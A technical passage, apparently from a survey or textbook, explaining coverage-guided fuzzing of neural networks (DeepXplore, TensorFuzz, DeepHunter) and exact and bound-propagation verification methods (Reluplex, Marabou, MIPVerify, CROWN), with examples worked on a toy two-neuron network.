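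Sign-sign coverage is defined on pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. Two tests cover a pair if both neurons change sign between them while every other neuron in the earlier layer keeps its sign. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proves that neuron coverage is a weaker requirement. If the margin counts as a neuron in the next layer, covering the pair of h2 and the margin takes one test with h2 off and another with h2 on and a negative margin. The second test is an adversarial input. The pair of h1 and the margin cannot be covered inside the square, because the margin stays positive wherever h2 is off. On a real network, a tester could not easily tell a pair that is impossible to cover from one that is difficult to cover. Sign-sign coverage also takes a lot of computation, so Xie and colleagues left criteria of this kind out of DeepHunter.

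Many more criteria exist. *Themis* (2024) lists some that count combinations of neurons within a layer or paths through several layers, and others that measure how surprising an input is compared with the training data. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool, DNNCov, that measures six of the structural criteria on the same tests.

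### DeepXplore

DeepXplore has no random mutations. It changes an input by gradient ascent, like PGD, but with coverage as part of the objective. Several networks start out agreeing that the input belongs to class c. The tool picks one of them, network j, and a neuron n that no test has yet activated, and maximises

Σ Fk(x)[c] − λ1·Fj(x)[c] + λ2·fn(x)

where Fk(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, the sum runs over all networks except j, and fn is the neuron's output. The first two terms push network j away from the shared label while holding the others to it. The last term raises coverage.

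Each step must also produce a realistic input. For images, the tool may make the whole picture lighter or darker, cover one small rectangle, or add several tiny black rectangles that imitate dirt on the lens. For Android apps, it may add entries to the file that declares the app's permissions and components, but may not remove any.

DeepXplore started from 2,000 seeds for each of the fifteen networks and found between 789 and 2,000 inputs per network that caused a disagreement. Finding each input took less than a second on average on a laptop. In one case, slightly darkening a road photograph made a driving network steer right, into a guard rail, instead of left.

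The method works only if the networks differ enough. DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 iterations when the training sets of two MNIST networks differed by a single image, but needed only 257 iterations on average when they differed by 10,000 images.

Pei and colleagues tested the coverage term by switching it on and off in three runs on MNIST:

| Run | Neuron coverage, off → on | Disagreements, off → on | Average L1 distance from the seed, off → on |
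|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 | 237.9 → 283.3 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 | 194.6 → 253.2 |
| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 | 170.8 → 182.7 |

The coverage term reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues accept this because they want varied failures, and they interpret the larger L1 distance (the sum of all pixel changes) as greater diversity. But they measure that distance between the generated images and their seeds, not between the generated images themselves, so larger changes of the same kind would also increase it.

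Better evidence that different neurons reflect different behaviour comes from comparing pairs of digit images on a network with 268 neurons. Each image activated about 84 neurons. On average, two images of the same digit had 74 activated neurons in common, and two images of different digits had 46. This supports the idea that tests with higher coverage include more kinds of input, but not that they expose more errors.

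### TensorFuzz

Odena and Goodfellow wanted a measure that treats neurons jointly and works on any architecture. TensorFuzz stores a vector of activations a(x) for every input in its queue, often just the logits or the layer before them. A mutant x' counts as new coverage if

‖a(x') − a(x)‖ > L for every stored x

where L is a distance that the tester chooses. To save time, the software searches for the nearest stored vector approximately.

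The two-neuron network shows how this can lead a search out of a misleading region. Let a(x) be (h1, h2), let L be 0.25, and suppose random mutations happen to produce the following inputs in turn:

| Input | (h1, h2) | Distance to nearest stored vector | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | Seed | 0.85 |
| (−0.3, −0.3) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| (−0.65, −0.65) | (0, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.55 |
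| (−0.8, −0.8) | (0, 0.6) | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| (−0.95, −0.95) | (0, 0.9) | 0.3 | −0.35 |

Square Attack's rule would reject the second input because it raises the margin. The fuzzer keeps it, and later mutants reach the error. The fuzzer explores the harmless side just as readily as that corner, but it finds the error because the network has so few distinct states. The queue can hold at most 14 inputs before any new input is too close to one of them, and by then it must include an input with h2 of at least 0.75, which is an error. A fuzzer cannot feasibly fill the space this way in a layer with hundreds of neurons.

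Odena and Goodfellow first used TensorFuzz to look for numerical errors. They trained an MNIST classifier with a deliberately unsafe implementation of the cross-entropy loss. No image in the dataset made it output NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation). The fuzzer found an input that did in all ten runs, while ten runs of random search with 100,000 samples each found none. Odena and Goodfellow doubt that gradients would help, because no ordinary number is closer to NaN than any other. A tester who already knew which operation was unsafe could still use gradients to push that operation's input towards overflow.

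They also compared a 32-bit MNIST network with a 16-bit copy. Reducing precision in this way, called quantisation, lets a network run with fewer computing resources. The two networks agreed on all 10,000 test images. The fuzzer searched within an L-infinity distance of 0.4 of test images and found disagreements for about 70% of those it tried, while random search with the same number of mutations found none. That distance is large enough for ordinary adversarial inputs to be common. Disagreements are much harder to find, because the two networks compute almost the same function and can differ only in a thin layer along the decision boundary.

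A third test used a small language model trained on Shakespeare. Over 24 hours, both TensorFuzz and random search made the model repeat words, but TensorFuzz made it produce six of ten forbidden words and random search only one.

### DeepHunter

Xie and colleagues criticised TensorFuzz for having only one kind of image mutation, random noise. The choice of mutation can determine whether a fuzzer finds an error. In the imagined 784-input network, whose margin depends on the average input, noise barely changes the average because the individual changes cancel out, whereas darkening the whole image changes it directly.

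DeepHunter ran for 24 hours with each of six coverage criteria on seven networks, from a 52-neuron MNIST classifier to ResNet-50. Every seed was an image the network classified correctly. The sixth criterion, bottom-k, counts neurons among the least active in their layer. The coverage figures are averages over the seven networks, and the error counts are totals.

| Criterion guiding the fuzzer | Coverage of the seeds | Coverage after fuzzing | Inputs causing errors |
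|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 28.3% | 33.9% | 19,500 |
| k-multisection | 28.8% | 75.8% | 34,600 |
| Boundary | 0.4% | 10.8% | 49,000 |
| Strong activation | 0.2% | 12.3% | 49,400 |
| Top-k | 41.4% | 45.6% | 49,500 |
| Bottom-k | 28.2% | 32.2% | 54,200 |

Coverage rose most for k-multisection, but this criterion led to fewer errors than four of the others. Bottom-k coverage rose by only four percentage points and led to the most errors. The percentages measure different things and are not strictly comparable, but a large gain in coverage did not mean many errors.

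Neuron coverage did badly partly because mutants stopped adding to it. On ResNet-20, a CIFAR-10 network, this happened after 24 batches, so the queue stopped growing. From then on, every mutant was a single change away from an image already in the queue, and the fuzzer found no errors. The experiments compare the criteria only with one another and not with the same fuzzer run without coverage guidance, so they do not show how many of the errors the mutations alone would have produced.

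DeepHunter's tests also exposed changes caused by quantisation. After Xie and colleagues cut all the weights from 32 to 16 bits, the seed images revealed no defects. DeepHunter's tests revealed between 36 and 164 on the smallest MNIST network and between 11,793 and 58,747 on ResNet-50, depending on the criterion.

### Whether coverage tracks faults

Ma and colleagues found that adding adversarial inputs to their test sets raised coverage, and argued from this that higher coverage means a better chance of finding defects. For LeNet-4, an MNIST network, adding images from a gradient attack that selects which pixels to change raised strong activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7%. But this also doubled the test set from 10,000 images to 20,000, and adding tests can never lower coverage. They did not add 10,000 ordinary images for comparison.

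Their own results include a counterexample. Adding 10,000 images from the C&W attack left strong activation coverage at 13.5% on LeNet-4 and 14.9% on LeNet-5, another MNIST network. A tester relying on that criterion would have judged these images worthless, although the attack is designed to produce errors.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) raised the general objection in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. In preliminary experiments with natural images, they found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of its images that the network misclassified. They also found adversarial inputs throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define. If adversarial inputs are that widespread, a search designed to find them will succeed in whichever part of the space it explores, so high coverage does not explain its success. *There is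 Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar result for the robustness of whole networks.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the claim more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* To raise coverage, they added a term to existing attacks that rewards more varied neuron activity. The resulting test sets exposed fewer defects and were more biased towards particular predicted classes, and their images were less natural. This agrees with the three DeepXplore runs, where the coverage term also reduced the number of failures found.

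One reply is that the early criteria measured the wrong thing. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) accept that neuron criteria correlate poorly with the quality of a test set. They instead measure how the tests' outputs are distributed across a whole layer, including how neurons vary together, which answers the complaint that earlier criteria treated neurons one by one. They report that this measure correlates strongly with the diversity of a test set and leads a fuzzer to more varied errors. However, a diverse test set can still miss faults, such as those in a small adversarial region.

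### Invalid inputs

A fuzzer's error count also depends on whether the original labels are still correct for the changed inputs. If a rotation turns a 6 into what people read as a 9, a network that labels it 9 is right and the reported error is false. Keeping perturbations small largely avoids this problem, but fuzzers often make much larger changes.

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2023) asked people to judge the outputs of several test generators. The assessors considered 84% of the inputs valid and could not recognise the other 16% as members of the task's domain. Some valid inputs did not keep the label the generator expected, so the share of false alarms can be higher than 16%. Automatic validity checks agreed with the assessors 78% of the time and worked less well on complex images. DeepHunter's totals were not checked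 for validity, so nobody knows how many of its 54,200 bottom-k errors a person would accept.

### Larger changes, and the limits of coverage

Fuzzing can find failures that norm-bounded attacks do not look for. An attack with an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255 excludes a photograph rotated by a few degrees, because rotation can change pixels near an edge by almost the full brightness range. It also looks only for wrong labels, while a fuzzer can check for crashes, NaN values or any other condition that a program can test. However, fuzzing results are evidence about robust accuracy only if the inputs stay inside the perturbation set, as TensorFuzz's did in the quantisation test.

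Even a test set that covered every possible combination of neurons being on or off, a much stricter criterion than any of those above, would not rule out errors. The two-neuron network has three such combinations, and the tests (0, 0), (−0.35, −0.35) and (−0.9, −0.5) cover them all and are all classified correctly. But where h2 is on, the margin runs from 1 down to −0.5, and a single test gives its value at only one point. The criterion is also unattainable for larger networks, since 268 ReLU neurons allow up to about 10^80 combinations.

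*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still divides coverage into a neuron's main range and its boundary regions, and adds criteria for whole layers. Some tools now combine fuzzing with proof. ACT, a framework from the University of New South Wales, generates mutants, runs them and checks the required property on many inputs in parallel, alongside a verifier that uses branch and bound. It came tenth of thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, but that ranking covers the whole framework and does not measure how much the fuzzing contributed. In *DeepGalaxy*, Xie and Zhang (2022) applied mutation testing to verifiers themselves.

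## Exact verification with Reluplex, Marabou and mixed-integer programming

A ReLU network is linear across all inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off neurons, so a solver can find the exact lowest margin among them without testing each one. A complete verifier does this for every pattern except those it proves it can skip, so it also searches for adversarial inputs.

A neuron that receives the weighted sum z and outputs h is off when z ≤ 0 and h = 0, and on when z ≥ 0 and h = z. Everything else is linear. The weights give one equation for each z, the lead over any one rival class is a difference of two scores, and an L-infinity perturbation set is a list of inequalities. Once we choose a state for every neuron, finding the lowest margin is a linear program, the minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints. Algorithms can solve each linear program in polynomial time,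 but n neurons have 2^n patterns of on and off states.

In the two-neuron network, z1 = x1 + x2 + 0.5 and z2 = −x1 − x2 − 1. At epsilon 1, z1 lies in [−1.5, 2.5] and z2 in [−3, 1]. Either neuron can be on or off, which gives four patterns:

| h1 | h2 | Sum s | Lowest margin | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −1 to −0.5 | 1 | Everywhere in the band |
| On | Off | −0.5 to 2 | 0.25 | (1, 1) |
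| Off | On | −2 to −1 | −0.5 | (−1, −1) |
| On | On | Impossible | – | – |

The last pattern is impossible because it would need s to be at least −0.5 and at most −1. The lowest margin in the square is therefore −0.5, at the corner that gradient attacks starting from the centre miss.

The same programs can find the robust radius by treating epsilon as a variable and minimising it, subject to a margin of at most zero. The smallest result over the four patterns is 5/6, which occurs with only h2 on and matches the earlier calculation.

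### Encoding a logic formula as a network

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) translated 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a neural network to argue that complete verification is NP-complete. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired the proof and simplified the network.

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". The question is whether any assignment of true and false satisfies the whole formula. Sälzer and Lange use this example, here with the variables renamed:

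(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d)

Let the network have four inputs between 0 and 1, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true. One neuron per clause checks whether the clause fails:

p1 = max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

p2 = max(0, a + c − b − 1)

p3 = max(0, b − c − d)

If all the inputs are 0 or 1, each of these neurons outputs 1 when its clause is false and 0 when its clause is true. For example, the second clause is false only when a and c are true and b is false.

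But a network also accepts fractions. If every input is ½, all three neurons output 0, and the same would happen for any formula, even one that no assignment satisfies. The network therefore needs two more neurons per input. For input a, max(0, a − ½) + max(0, ½ − a) is the distance from ½, which reaches its maximum of ½ only when a is 0 or 1. The output is

y = (sum of the four distances from ½) − p1 − p2 − p3

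It reaches 2 exactly when the inputs form a satisfying assignment, such as (0, 1, 0, 1). The network has 11 ReLU neurons in one hidden layer.

To turn this into a robustness problem, let the margin be 1.5 − y and let the perturbation set contain every point within ½ of the centre (½, ½, ½, ½). At the centre, y is 0 and the network is right. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, the lowest margin is −0.5, so there is an adversarial input. If a four-variable formula has no satisfying assignment and each clause uses three different variables, y never exceeds 1, so the margin stays at 0.5 or above. This is because at least one clause always lowers y by a full point, either through its own neuron or because its inputs have moved away from 0 and 1.

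The construction works for formulas of any size, with 1.5 replaced by (n − 1)/2 for n variables. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

In the original proof, Katz and colleagues used different neurons to force the inputs towards 0 and 1, but Sälzer and Lange point out that these accept every value in between, including ½. The other half of the proof, which must show that a "yes" answer has short evidence that is quick to check, also had a gap. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the evidence, but did not show that one with reasonably few digits always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off pattern, which a linear program can check.

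Their repaired theorem is also stronger. The problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and constants are limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value. But NP-hardness describes the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify.

### Reluplex

Reluplex extends the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their allowed bounds. The algorithm picks a variable that is out of bounds, corrects it and adjusts others so that the equations still hold. It stops when all the variables are within bounds, or when it reaches one that it cannot correct, which proves that there is no solution.

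Reluplex treats a neuron's input z and output h as separate variables and temporarily allows h to differ from max(0, z). Once all variables are within their bounds, it repairs a neuron by setting h to max(0, z) or by setting z to h. A repair may push other variables out of bounds, which Reluplex then corrects with simplex steps. It waits until it has repaired the same neuron five times before splitting the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off.

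Suppose we ask for an input that gives the two-neuron network a margin of at most −0.2. Here is one possible run, with the bookkeeping left out.

| Step | (x1, x2) | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at the centre | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Raise h2 to correct the margin | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Set z2 to h2 and bring the inputs within bounds | (−1, −0.7) | −1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
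| Set h1 to max(0, z1) | (−1, −0.7) | −1.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| Raise h2 to correct the margin | (−1, −0.7) | −1.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Set z2 to h2 | (−1, −0.8) | −1.3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Every neuron is now consistent, so (−1, −0.8) is an adversarial input, and Reluplex found it without splitting. Unlike a gradient attack, Reluplex can raise h2 while the neuron is off and only then search for inputs that switch it on, as the second row shows.

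In a less fortunate run, Reluplex would start by raising h1. Even at its limit of 2.5, h1 brings the margin down only to 0.25, so h2 would have to rise as well. But z1 and z2 always add up to −0.5, so they cannot both be positive, and the repairs may keep undoing each other. Reluplex then splits on the first neuron. If it is on, z2 is at most −0.5, the second neuron is off, and the margin is at least 0.25, which rules out this case. The search continues with the first neuron off.

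Katz and colleagues found that once Reluplex had split on about 10% of the neurons, the tighter bounds often fixed all the others. When a contradiction depends only on an early split, Reluplex also undoes the later splits without exploring their other cases. It uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness.

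### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, stored its decisions in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. A set of 45 neural networks totalling less than 3 megabytes was a possible replacement. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers, and its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. The network scores five pieces of advice (clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

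Katz and colleagues checked ten properties that cover whole regions of input space, not just the surroundings of one input. The table lists eight of them, with total times for the runs that finished.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
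| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder ahead and moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near and coming from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
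| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The last counterexample confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original table that had also appeared in simulations. The developers planned to retrain the network. They judged the 35 counterexamples to the second property acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice.

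A network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10^90 on/off patterns, but the first property took only about 1.5 million splits over 41 networks. No search in the table went more than 69 splits deep on average. The time-outs show that pruning does not always work this well.

Katz and colleagues also tested one network for robustness around five inputs. For one input, Reluplex took 24 seconds to find an adversarial input at an L-infinity epsilon of 0.05 and about 10 minutes to prove that none existed at 0.025. For another, it proved robustness at every epsilon tested, but the time rose from 6 seconds at 0.01 to about 4 hours at 0.1. A larger epsilon lets more neurons switch between on and off, so there are more on/off patterns to consider.

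General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex on eight simple queries with a four-hour limit each. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in a second each and timed out on the rest. Among solvers for logic and arithmetic, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none.

### Marabou

Marabou began in 2019 as a new implementation of Reluplex with its own simplex engine. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) report in *Marabou 2.0* that the tool's default method is now DeepSoI, which adds up how far all the neurons are from satisfying h = max(0, z) and tries to reduce this total to zero. If it succeeds, it has found a counterexample. If not, Marabou splits on the neuron it estimates has the largest effect on the total. It also recomputes bounds layer by layer for each new case, a technique called bound propagation.

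The first version of Marabou supported only ReLU and maximum functions. Marabou 2.0 handles several other piecewise-linear functions exactly, including absolute value and leaky ReLU. It handles the smooth functions sigmoid and tanh by refining linear approximations, and replaces softmax with a looser approximation. It can also split the work among several processors. By default, it divides the input region if the network has at most ten inputs, and otherwise divides the problem by the neurons' states.

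Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 problems, using one processor core and a one-hour limit. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 problems and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory use fell from 604 to 57 megabytes.

Marabou can also produce a proof that an independent program can check. The proof records the tree of cases and, for each case at the end of a branch, a combination of the equations that the variables' bounds cannot satisfy. Marabou produced proofs for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu problems. These proofs contained more than 1.46 million final cases. Marabou's checker confirmed over 99.99% of them, and a separate solver confirmed the rest. Version 2.0 cannot yet produce proofs for smooth activation functions or in parallel mode.

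In one application, researchers used Marabou to search for infinite loops in a robot's navigation. They joined several copies of the control network, one per time step, and used Marabou to look for a starting state to which the robot would return. Marabou found loops in cases where gradient-based methods found none, and some of the loops also occurred on a real robot.

In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou solved 594 problems and came second to α,β-CROWN, which solved 721. Marabou was the highest-ranked tool that ran without a graphics processor. Wu and colleagues say that its gap to verifiers that use graphics processors was widest on larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* does not list Marabou among the entrants.

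Researchers still use Marabou, mostly on small networks and as a base for new methods. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) applies it to networks from the space sector with a single layer of 10 neurons, where it always reached a definite answer. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses its proofs for simplified versions of networks. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (July 2026) added a new rule for choosing splits to the latest version and tested it on networks with up to six layers of 256 neurons. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) used Marabou and α,β-CROWN to test a method that learns extra constraints during the search.

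### Four inequalities for each neuron

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues built a verifier, MIPVerify, that translates a network into such a program and passes it to a standard optimiser. If z lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, one ReLU neuron becomes four inequalities and a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

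h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u · a

h ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

When a is 0, the first and third inequalities force h to 0. When a is 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z. In each case, the other two inequalities rule out no values the neuron can take.

The optimiser first lets each a take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. The minimum of this program can't be higher than the true minimum, so if it is positive, the network is robust. If it is negative and some a is a fraction, the optimiser splits the problem into two cases, a = 0 and a = 1, and solves a linear program for each.

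For the two-neuron network at epsilon 1, with the bounds [−1.5, 2.5] and [−3, 1], the first linear program gives a minimum of −0.5 at (−1, −1). One a is 0 and the other is 1, so no split is necessary. At epsilon 0.8, the first linear program gives a minimum of 0.1, which proves that no adversarial input exists.

This works only because the bounds are tight. The encoding is often called big-M, because a large constant M can stand in for both −l and u. The inequalities still hold, but with M = 10, the first linear program at epsilon 0.8 gives a minimum of about −8.3. When z2 is 0.6, that program allows h2 to be 5.3, so the optimiser has to split before it can prove anything. Katz and colleagues used a very large M when they tested Gurobi, which may partly explain why Gurobi timed out whenever a problem needed splits. The large input regions of the ACAS Xu problems would also have loosened any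 bounds.

Tjeng and colleagues get their bounds in two stages. Interval arithmetic, which adds up the lowest and the highest possible contribution of each incoming value, is quick but loose. If it shows that z is never positive or never negative, the neuron is stably off or stably on and needs no 0/1 variable. The verifier computes tighter bounds with linear programs only for the remaining neurons. Switching off one feature at a time shows how much each contributes on an MNIST network with 4,804 neurons at epsilon 0.1:

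| Version of the verifier | Mean time per image | Timed out |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 3.5 seconds | 0% |
| Linear programs for all bounds, without interval arithmetic first | 7.8 seconds | 0% |
| Bounds valid for every possible image, not just the perturbation set | 58 seconds | 0.47% |
| The larger of −l and u used for both | 4,598 seconds | 3% |

With all its features enabled, the verifier examined fewer than two cases per image on average. The last version spent nearly all its time computing bounds.

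### Unstable neurons and running time

A neuron is unstable if its bounds allow it to be either on or off. The running time depends much more on the number of unstable neurons than on the size of the network. The table gives averages per MNIST image at epsilon 0.1.

| Network | Trained on | ReLU neurons | Unstable | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional | Bounds from linear programs | 48,064 | 312 | 46 seconds |
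| Small convolutional | Bounds from linear programs | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 seconds |
| Small convolutional | PGD inputs | 4,804 | 546 | 136 seconds |
| Two hidden layers | PGD inputs | 400 | 55 | 3.7 seconds |
| One hidden layer | Bounds from semidefinite programs | 500 | 298 | 312 seconds |

The network with 500 neurons took nearly seven times as long to verify as the one with 48,064. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the one trained on PGD inputs took almost 40 times as long as the other. The number of wrong classes left to check also matters. The bounds ruled out no wrong classes in advance for the slowest network, but almost seven of the nine for the large convolutional one.

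Tjeng and colleagues report that MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the nearest adversarial input on small MNIST networks. They took the Reluplex times from another paper, so the exact factor is uncertain.

Besides the MNIST network with a robust accuracy of exactly 95.62%, they determined the exact robust accuracy of four others by checking every test image. A network with two hidden layers reached 90.26% at epsilon 0.1. Three convolutional networks, trained for larger perturbations, reached 89.32% at 0.2, 74.21% at 0.3 and 51.02% at 0.4. For the networks with accuracies of 95.62% and 90.26%, checking all 10,000 images took about ten hours on eight processors.

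The largest network they verified classifies CIFAR-10 images and has 107,496 neurons. At epsilon 8/255, the verifier timed out on only 0.31% of the images, so the robust accuracy lies between 22.40% and 22.71%. This low timeout rate depended on training that keeps most neurons stable. The network misclassifies 72.93% of the images even without an attack.

MIPVerify timed out on some images for the slow 500-neuron network, so it could only bound the robust accuracy between 69.19% and 85.64%. An incomplete verifier designed for that network's training method proved robustness for 372 of the images on which MIPVerify timed out. Tjeng and colleagues suggest training networks to have more stable neurons, and found that setting many weights to zero also makes verification easier.

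Mixed-integer programming is still used for small networks. Marabou can pass a problem to Gurobi after computing the bounds, because some problems are easier for Gurobi and others for Marabou's own search. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, also uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, with tight bounds from bound propagation.

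## Bound propagation with branch and bound

Solving a linear program for every case becomes slow on large networks. Bound propagation calculates a lower bound on the margin with little more than matrix multiplications. This bound is often looser than the one from the linear program, so the verifier has to split the problem into more cases, but each case takes so much less time that the leading verifiers now use bound propagation.

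### Interval bounds

Interval bounds give every neuron a lowest and a highest possible value. If a neuron receives z = w·x + b and each input can move by up to epsilon from its original value x0, then z lies between

w·x0 + b − epsilon·Σ|wi| and w·x0 + b + epsilon·Σ|wi|

Applying the ReLU to both ends gives the range of the neuron's output. The next layer uses the same formula, with the centre and half-width of each incoming range in place of x0 and epsilon. Bounding a layer this way takes about as much arithmetic as running it twice.

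Take the two-neuron network at epsilon 0.75, where the lowest margin is 0.25, at (−0.75, −0.75). The formula puts z1 between −1 and 2 and z2 between −2.5 and 0.5, so h1 is at most 2 and h2 at most 0.5. The margin is therefore at least

1 − 0.3 × 2 − 1.5 × 0.5 = −0.35

This bound is inconclusive because the true minimum could be on either side of zero. The bound is loose because it combines neuron values that never occur together. Neuron h1 reaches 2 only at (0.75, 0.75), and h2 reaches 0.5 only at the opposite corner. In a deep network, each layer loosens the bound further in the same way.

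### The triangle and the CROWN lines

A tighter method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. For an unstable neuron with bounds l < 0 < u, three inequalities enclose the graph of the ReLU in a triangle:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u). (The mixed-integer encoding reduces to the same triangle when its 0/1 variable may take fractions.) Finding the lowest margin that these triangles allow still takes a linear program. CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, take as their starting point, avoids the program by keeping only one lower line per neuron:

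h ≥ α·z, for some α between 0 and 1

CROWN then works backwards from the margin. Where h has a negative weight, a larger h lowers the margin, so CROWN replaces h with its upper line, and where the weight is positive, it uses the lower line. Repeating this layer by layer gives a linear function a·x + c that is never higher than the margin. Its minimum over the perturbation set is a·x0 + c − epsilon·Σ|ai|.

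Both neurons in the two-neuron network have negative weights, so both need their upper lines:

h1 ≤ (2/3)·(z1 + 1)

h2 ≤ (1/6)·(z2 + 2.5)

Substituting these gives m ≥ 0.325 + 0.05·(x1 + x2). Since x1 + x2 is at least −1.5, the margin is at least 0.25, which is the true minimum.

CROWN needs no split here because the margin subtracts ReLUs, which makes it concave. It is therefore lowest at one end of the range of x1 + x2, and both upper lines touch their ReLUs at both ends. Other concave margins can still need a split. For example, if the neurons were max(0, x1 + x2) and max(0, x1 − x2), and the margin were 1 − 0.5·h1 − 0.5·h2, the true minimum at epsilon 0.75 would again be 0.25. The upper lines would give a lower bound of −0.125, because the two neurons reach their highest values at different corners.

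In a deeper network, CROWN also needs l and u for the neurons in every hidden layer. It finds them by treating each neuron's z as if it were the output and working back to the inputs. A network has far more hidden neurons than outputs, so computing these intermediate bounds can take most of the running time.

### Tuning the slopes with alpha-CROWN

The slope α matters only for neurons that need a lower line. To get one, change the margin of the two-neuron network to 1 + 0.3·h1 − 1.5·h2. Its lowest value at epsilon 0.75 is still 0.25, at the same corner, but h1 now has a positive weight. With the lower line α·z1, CROWN's bound comes to

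0.25 − 0.3·α

A common rule sets α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves less space between the two lines. For h1, the rule gives α = 1 because h1's range extends further above zero than below it. The bound is then −0.05, which proves nothing, whereas α = 0 would give a bound of 0.25.

Alpha-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound. Like PGD, it uses backpropagation, but PGD changes the input instead of the slopes. In this example, the bound rises as α falls, so the ascent ends at α = 0, where the bound proves robustness. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping early can make the bound looser but not invalid.

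### Splitting neurons or the input region

All these bounds are sound because the upper lines never go below the ReLU and the lower lines never go above it. But a bound may be negative only because of the gap between a line and the ReLU, and tuning slopes can't always remove that gap. In the example with x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, both neurons use upper lines, and l and u fix the slopes of those lines.

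Branch and bound removes the slack by splitting the problem into cases. The verifier first bounds the whole problem. If the bound isn't positive, it splits the problem in two and bounds each case. It discards every case with a positive bound and splits the rest further. If no cases are left, the network is robust.

Suppose a verifier has only interval bounds for the original two-neuron network at epsilon 0.75, and splits on h2:

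- **h2 off.** Now h2 is 0 and h1 is at most 2, so the margin is at least 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.
- **h2 on.** If the verifier does nothing else, h1 can still be 2 and h2 can still be 0.5, so the bound remains −0.35. But h2 is on only where x1 + x2 is at most −1, which makes z1 at most −0.5 and switches h1 off. The margin is then at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

Both bounds are positive, so one split proves robustness, but only if the verifier also applies the constraint from h2 to h1.

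Splitting the input region also works. We first cut the square at x1 = 0. In the right half, h2 is always off and the interval bound is 0.4. The bound on the left half is −0.125, so we cut that half again at x2 = 0. The bounds on the two quarters are 0.1 and 0.625, which completes the proof with three boxes.

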